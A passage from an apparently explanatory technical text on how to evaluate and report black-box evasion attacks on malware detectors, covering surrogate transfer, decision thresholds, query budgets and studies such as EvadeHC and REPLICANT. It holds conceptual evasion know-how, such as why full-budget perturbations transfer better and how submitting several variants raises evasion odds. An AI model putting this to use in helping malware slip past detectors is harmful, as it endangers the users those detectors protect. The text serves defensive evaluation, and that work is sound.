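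With two equally common digits, a test error near 50% could also mean that the forest called almost every picture an 8. The attack would then have succeeded on nearly all the 9s and very few of the 8s. Separate error rates for the two digits would show whether this happened.

On DREBIN, random forests were the most robust targets. With 30 added features, the highest evasion rate for any surrogate was 15%, compared with 5% before the attack. The attacker changes only a few features per app, and Demontis and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these would affect all the trees. They could not run their white-box attack on random forests, which have no gradient, so all the modified apps came from attacks on other kinds of model. The 15% is therefore a weak lower bound on the evasion rate that an attack designed for forests could achieve.

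### A file that barely passes the surrogate

The thresholds of the surrogate and the target also affect transfer. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.0 above the surrogate's threshold, and each feature the attacker adds lowers the surrogate's score by 0.4 and the target's by 0.3. The app starts 0.8 above the target's threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 1.2 above it at 2%, where the threshold is lower.

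| Attack | Features added | Fall in target's score | Target at 0.5% false alarms | Target at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops once past the surrogate | 3 | 0.9 | Evades | Flagged |
| Spends a budget of 5 | 5 | 1.5 | Evades | Evades |

An attack that stops at the surrogate's boundary leaves no margin for differences between the surrogate and the target. It evades the target at one operating point and fails at the other, while an attack that uses its full perturbation budget succeeds at both. Demontis and colleagues used full-budget attacks for this reason, and note that files a model misclassifies with more confidence are widely known to transfer better. Measurements by Tramèr and colleagues support this: moving a picture just past the undefended network's boundary took a perturbation of 1.64 on average, and moving it past the defended network's boundary as well could take another 0.63.

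The attacks also differ in whether they depend on the surrogate's threshold. An attack that uses its whole budget tries to minimize the score and doesn't use the threshold. An attack that stops at the boundary produces different files at different surrogate thresholds, so a study has to report how it set the surrogate's threshold as well as the target's.

Stopping at the boundary also changes the shape of the curve. In the example, an attack that does this never adds more than three features, so its transfer curve is flat from a budget of three onwards. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a reader could mistake that plateau for robustness, although two more features would have been enough to evade detection.

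### Queries are a second budget

Some black-box attackers can submit files to the target and see its verdicts. The number of files they can submit then limits the attack, as ε does. Dang and colleagues give the example of an email provider, which may block an account that sends too many suspicious attachments. Because most of their attacks needed hundreds of queries, they also suggest that a detector could store earlier submissions and look for groups of similar files.

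Without a limit on queries, a good attack and a poor one may have similar evasion rates. Dang and colleagues found that, at the default thresholds, EvadeHC and a baseline that kept altering files at random both got every malicious file past PDFRATE and a second detector, Hidost. But the baseline needed up to 450 times as many queries to PDFRATE, and against Hidost it took an average of 6.7 hours per file, compared with 5 minutes for EvadeHC. With a stricter threshold for Hidost and a limit of 2,500 queries, the evasion rates were 62% for EvadeHC, 50% for an earlier attack that could see the detector's scores, and 8% for an improved version of random search.

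Besides querying the detector, an attacker spends time checking that altered files are still malicious. In the same study, each check took about 45 seconds in a test system. Dang and colleagues suggest combining queries, checks and alterations into one total, for example by counting each check as half a query and each alteration as a hundredth of a query. The total makes attacks easier to compare, but a defender who can limit only queries needs the number of queries separately.

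With two budgets, the evasion rate depends on both the permitted change and the permitted number of queries, as in this invented example:

| Largest change | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| 20 features | 15% | 38% | 61% |

The detector looks robust at 10 queries, where the curve against the number of features is almost flat, but it misses more than half the malware at 1,000 queries. A study should therefore vary one budget while holding the other fixed, and repeat this at several stated levels of the fixed budget.

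Transfer attacks can involve hidden queries to the target. Suppose an attacker alters each file against ten surrogates and submits all ten versions to the target, making up to ten queries per file. If each version evaded 20% of the time and the outcomes were independent, at least one version would evade for 89% of the files. The true figure would probably be lower, since attacks tend to fail on the same files. Choosing the best surrogate after seeing the results is a milder form of the same problem, because the highest rate in a column assumes an attacker who already knew which surrogate to use.

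Readers cannot tell from the term "black-box" how many queries an attacker had. Demontis and colleagues give the black-box attacker no queries in their paper, but their slides define a black-box attack as one with query access to the model.

Recent attacks combine transfer and queries. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on a surrogate to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to an Android app and when to submit the app to the target, which returned only its verdict. The attack success rate averaged 78.8% across seven detectors and three sets of features. Earlier attacks averaged about 57% to 65%, based on the paper's relative figures. All the attacks in the comparison had the same pieces of code to add and the same access to the target, so the difference comes from how each attack chose which pieces to add.

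McFadden and colleagues also compared two kinds of transfer across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. Transferring the trained program gave a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than transferring the finished files that had evaded the surrogate. Unlike a finished file, the program could react to the target's verdicts. A detector that does well against transferred files may therefore do much worse against an attacker who can also make some queries.

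### What makes a black-box result comparable

A black-box result belongs on the same axes as a white-box curve if the two tests differ only in what the attacker knows. The report then needs to state:

- **The operating point.** The target's threshold has to be the same in both tests, with its false-alarm rate measured on unaltered harmless files. The surrogate's threshold matters too if the attack stops at the boundary.
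- **The malware and the measure.** Both tests should use the same malicious files and the same evasion rate, including files missed before the attack. If the result is a test error, the report has to give the mix of files behind it.
- **The permitted changes.** The unit, the rules about additions and removals, and the grid of budgets should match. With many pairs of models, a study can print a table at a few budgets, plot curves for the most effective surrogates and publish the rest as data.
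- **The surrogate.** Its type, settings, features and training data affect the result, as does the way the researchers chose it. Agreement with the target on the same files is also useful. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, the surrogate's accuracy was 73.97% against the target's 88.20%, so some failed transfers may be due to a poor copy.
- **The queries.** The report should give the limit per file, whether the target returns a score or only a verdict, and how many altered versions of each file the attacker may submit.

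It also needs the white-box curve, because the distance between the two curves estimates how much the defender gains by keeping the detector secret. For the simple linear SVM on DREBIN, assuming all the results are at 0.5% false alarms, the white-box attack reached 56% evasion with 10 added features, and the attack using the best of the ten surrogates reached 38%. With 30 added features they reached 95% and 90%, so secrecy helped very little against an attacker who could make that many changes.
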